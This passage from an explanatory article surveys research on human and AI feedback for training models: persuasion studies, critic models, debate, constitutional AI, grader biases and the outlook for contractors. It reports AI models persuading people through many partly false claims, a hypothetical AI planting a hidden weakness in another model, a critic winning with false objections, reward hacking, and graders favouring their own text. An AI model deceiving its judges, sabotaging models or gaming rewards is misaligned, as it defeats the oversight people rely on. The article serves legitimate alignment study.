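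The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They increased agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and AI increased it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to a charity as professional canvassers did.

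AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. AI wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

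The listeners were survey participants giving opinions on policy questions, which have no correct answer. Nobody asked them to find errors or paid them for accuracy, and the models had instructions to persuade. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a model would mislead a pharmacist checking its advice on medicines. But asking people to check may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues asked paid judges to look up facts, and they still missed most of the factual errors.

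AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again in September. That fading would not protect a model's training, because a contractor submits her verdict within minutes of reading the answer. Limiting the length of answers might help more, since she would have fewer claims to check.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike was optimistic because he thought people can evaluate work they could not produce. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he pointed out that computer scientists believe this is true of a large class of formal problems. Solving a sudoku, for instance, takes much longer than the minute needed to check the answer. Sports spectators can tell who is winning although they could never play at that level, and an employer can usually tell whether an employee is useful without redoing their work.

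He also gave cases where the reverse holds. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key it is very hard to confirm that the encrypted file contains one.

The exceptions that matter most for training involve someone trying to get past the check. Go programs that beat every human player can lose to simple tricks designed against them. Leike imagined an AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. If the code is too dangerous to run, reviewers also can't use their best test, and rewriting the code might be easier than finding the flaw.

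Checking an answer may be easier than producing it but still too hard for the person asked to do it. A mathematician can spend years looking for a proof that specialists check in a month, but a contractor with ten minutes and no training in the field can't check it. In Wen's reading task, checking was hardly easier than answering, because both required reading the passage.

### Letting a model explain the faults

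Leike's remedy was to have a critic model point out possible faults for the judge to check.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment that Leike cited and described it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to imitate criticisms that people had written of summaries, then gave the models' criticisms to other people who were looking for flaws. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped with summaries whose writers had deliberately included misleading statements.

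Leike called the result surprisingly strong but suggested that the contractors may not have been very careful, or that models may simply be good at noticing random flaws. Ordinary readers could have found these flaws themselves with enough patience, so the experiment shows that a critic can make up for limited attention, but not that it can make up for missing knowledge.

OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a critic model called CriticGPT.

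1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as though she had just discovered it.
2. Several models wrote criticisms of the altered code.
3. The contractor compared the criticisms. She knew where the bug was, so she could easily tell which ones had caught it.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic.

Planting a bug in code partly solves the problem of judging a stronger model, because the contractor has an answer that the model reviewing the code lacks. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the models' criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

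The critics also invented bugs. An invented bug can do as much harm as a missed one, because a contractor who believes it will mark down correct code. OpenAI could make a critic list more problems, but then more of them were false. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution in this experiment was to reject false alarms.

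Planting mistakes also has a limit, because contractors can only plant the ones they can think of. A pharmacist could train a critic model to notice a missing warning about warfarin, but not a drug interaction that no pharmacist has discovered.

### Showing people both sides

Help from a model can also make people too trusting. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, then discussed them with a model they knew was usually right. People answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% with the model's help. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

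But a developer can't learn anything from feedback that approves every answer. For training, people need to be able to spot the quarter of answers that are wrong. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. Offering a bonus for questioning the model well made no measurable difference.

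In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and models had done better together than either did alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed facts that the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

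In a debate, the two sides also answer each other. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 people in five experiments. The researchers chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. They wrote one true and one false statement about each of ten aspects of every subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief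 about the subject and half with a false one.

Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges with a single adviser were right about 50% of the time. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% may be little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, because the margin of error with about 100 people per experiment is roughly ten points. The best result, 65.3%, came from groups of people whose votes the researchers weighted.

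According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, debates helped when the models could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and gave less consistent results otherwise. One study found that debaters helped only if they were themselves better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Debate as a way to train

These experiments measured single verdicts. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the model makes many thousands of attempts to find what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a weaker model in place of a human judge. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers kept the answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure the results.

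A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote a solution, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight earned 0.75. Without a critic, over-optimisation soon began and accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. If the solution earned r, the critic earned 1 − r, so each could gain only at the other's expense. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up for much longer. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

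(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

Debate needed further restrictions to work. In early trials, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 50 to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues discuss another study from 2026 in which the critic learned to win with false criticisms. No people judged in either study, so the results apply to human feedback only if people resist such tactics at least as well as a small model does.

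### Can a grader model replace the judge?

A developer can also leave people out of most comparisons. Anthropic described a well-known way to do this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022).

1. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, for example that a reply should not encourage illegal or harmful acts.
2. A model that had already learned to be helpful answered requests meant to provoke harmful replies.
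3. The model criticised each answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewrites.
4. The retrained model wrote two answers to each request, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle.
5. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on people's comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

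The third step resembles imitation learning from language feedback, except that a model writes the comments. People still supplied the principles and many of the requests, compared responses for helpfulness, and judged the finished model. Their role shifted from deciding individual cases to writing rules and checking results.

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), it can match human feedback on summaries and conversation at much lower cost, although many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

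Grader models can also be more consistent than ordinary contractors. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants respect people's ability to make their own decisions, 468 workers on Prolific rated 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 had an agreement score of 0.58 with the workers' average rating, while an individual worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others. When the researchers read the answers on which o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to agree with o3.

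On HealthBench, automated graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, and on GDPval nearly as often. But these comparisons use questions where experts' verdicts are a reasonable standard. They can't show whether a grader is reliable on work that people are unable to judge, because a grader that agrees with mistaken experts is also mistaken.

AI graders also have biases. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those of other writers. The better a model became at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This would distort training if a developer used one version of a model to grade the next.

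A grader can also approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested two graders on programming tasks. The more expensive grader praised a bug in code that handles touching time intervals. When the researchers asked it to write the code itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its answers contained variants of the same bug. A smaller grader solved the task all three times and was not misled by the faulty code. Three attempts are too few for precise conclusions, but a developer can have a grader try a task for pennies before trusting it to judge that task.

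Using several graders helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 errors that a specialised grader had made with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three larger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may instead be errors in the reference answers, and only a person rechecking them could tell.

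*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula that explains the problem. If K graders each have an error rate ε, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With no correlation, three graders cut the variance by two thirds. With a correlation of 0.7, they cut it by only 20%, and a panel of any size could cut it by no more than 30%. The best panel of three small models in the study was right 89.61% of the time. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time and cost a third as much to run. Debating each other made the graders less accurate.

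Carro and colleagues also found that AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started far more accurate than the human judges, so they had less to gain.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using graders to supplement experts instead of replacing them. A grader scores every answer and experts score a sample. Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it passes 82% and experts pass 74%. A simple correction subtracts this eight-point difference from 80%, giving 72%. Kim recommends having experts score more of the kinds of answer where the grader predicts their scores poorly. The correction depends on the experts being right, so it can't remove a mistake they share with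 the grader.

### Will developers need fewer people?

Contractors and vendors describe the demand for human judgement differently. Contractors such as the linguist who spoke to Dzieza say that work runs out once a model has learned what they know, while vendors such as Mercor report rapidly growing sales.

Both accounts can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a vendor has projects in 100 specialties, and each lasts five months, until the model no longer needs help. The vendor can keep 100 projects going by starting 20 new ones a month. If it starts 25 a month, its sales rise, even though each specialist's project still ends after five months.

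Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work people get. A vendor that replaces general contractors at $20 an hour with physicians at $160 pays eight times as much for the same hours. The shift towards experts could therefore account for much of the vendors' growth even if total hours haven't increased.

Better methods reduce the number of judgements needed for each task. If Ye and Benton's savings of up to 20 times carried over to human experts, a developer would have to train on up to 20 times as many tasks to buy as many judgements as before. Developers might do this, since lower costs make it worthwhile to teach models skills that were once too expensive, but it isn't guaranteed.

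Contractors without specialist knowledge seem the most likely to lose work, because grader models are already at least as consistent as they are on some tasks. There is stronger evidence that specialists will still be needed to check the graders, since graders can't detect errors they share. But that work may consist of small samples of difficult cases in fields that keep changing, so a pharmacist, for example, could earn a high hourly rate on one project and have little reason to expect another.
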